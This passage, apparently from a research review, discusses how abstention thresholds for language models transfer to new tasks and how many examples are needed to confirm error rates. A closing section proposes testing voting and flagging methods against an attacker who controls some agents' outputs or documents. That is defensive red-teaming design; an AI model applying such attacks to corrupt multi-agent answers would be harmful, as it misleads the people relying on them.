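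When the new questions resemble the old ones, thresholds carry over well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one random half of a test set and applied them to the other half. The share of questions the system abstained on was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This is the easiest possible case, and the result doesn't show how often the system's answers were wrong.

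*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention on nine kinds of changed input, with three runs of each and a target error rate of at most 10%. Across two abstention rules on two models, the average error rate was 4.8% to 6.4%, but 3 to 6 of the 27 tests for each combination exceeded the target. The thresholds are guaranteed to meet the target only 90% of the time, so nearly three violations in 27 would be unremarkable even on familiar questions. The thresholds therefore held up fairly well, although the systems answered only 33% to 60% of the questions.

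A likely cause of the trouble was that tasks had different numbers of options, which changes how much confidence a given probability indicates. A score that also used the number of options and the gap between the two highest probabilities did better. Althoubi's finding that confidence scores keep their ranking but not their scale across model families suggests a similar problem.

Other thresholds failed by withholding every answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied thresholds set on MMLU-Pro to ARC, a set of school science questions, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the ARC questions. No method of transferring the threshold between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of open-ended questions, allowed any answers, even with some examples from the new set.

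The usual remedy is to reset the threshold using examples of the new task. The number needed depends on the target error rate. A system with a true error rate of 10% would get 25 questions in a row right 7% of the time, so a perfect score on 25 examples is not enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. Showing that requires 29 examples with no errors, or 46 with one error. Showing that the error rate is below 1% requires 299 examples with no errors. Only questions the system answers count toward these totals, so a system that abstains more often needs more examples overall.

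Thresholds set on one task can still work on a similar one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and used them on FactScore, both of which test facts in longer texts. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, though results were worse than on LongFact.

### Tests against an attacker who knows the flag

The missing experiment on attacks would give the attacker full knowledge of the system and control of a fixed number of outputs or documents. It would compare plain voting, discarding, weighting and withholding on the same questions, with a new attack designed for each, because an attack that fails against one rule may succeed against another. The researchers would need to count accepted wrong answers, lost right answers and forced refusals separately. They should also test a plain vote on the agents' first answers, with the same total number of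 calls as the other methods. If a flagging method beat that vote while the attacker controlled fewer than half the members, its flags would be worth having under attack.

For unfamiliar inputs, researchers should fix the thresholds before testing and report the error rate on each new task, because an average across tasks can hide failures. Each task needs about 250 answered questions to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true error rate of 15% from a target of 10% at the 5% significance level. Repeating the test after resetting the threshold on 50 examples from each new task would show whether the threshold or the flag itself caused the failures.
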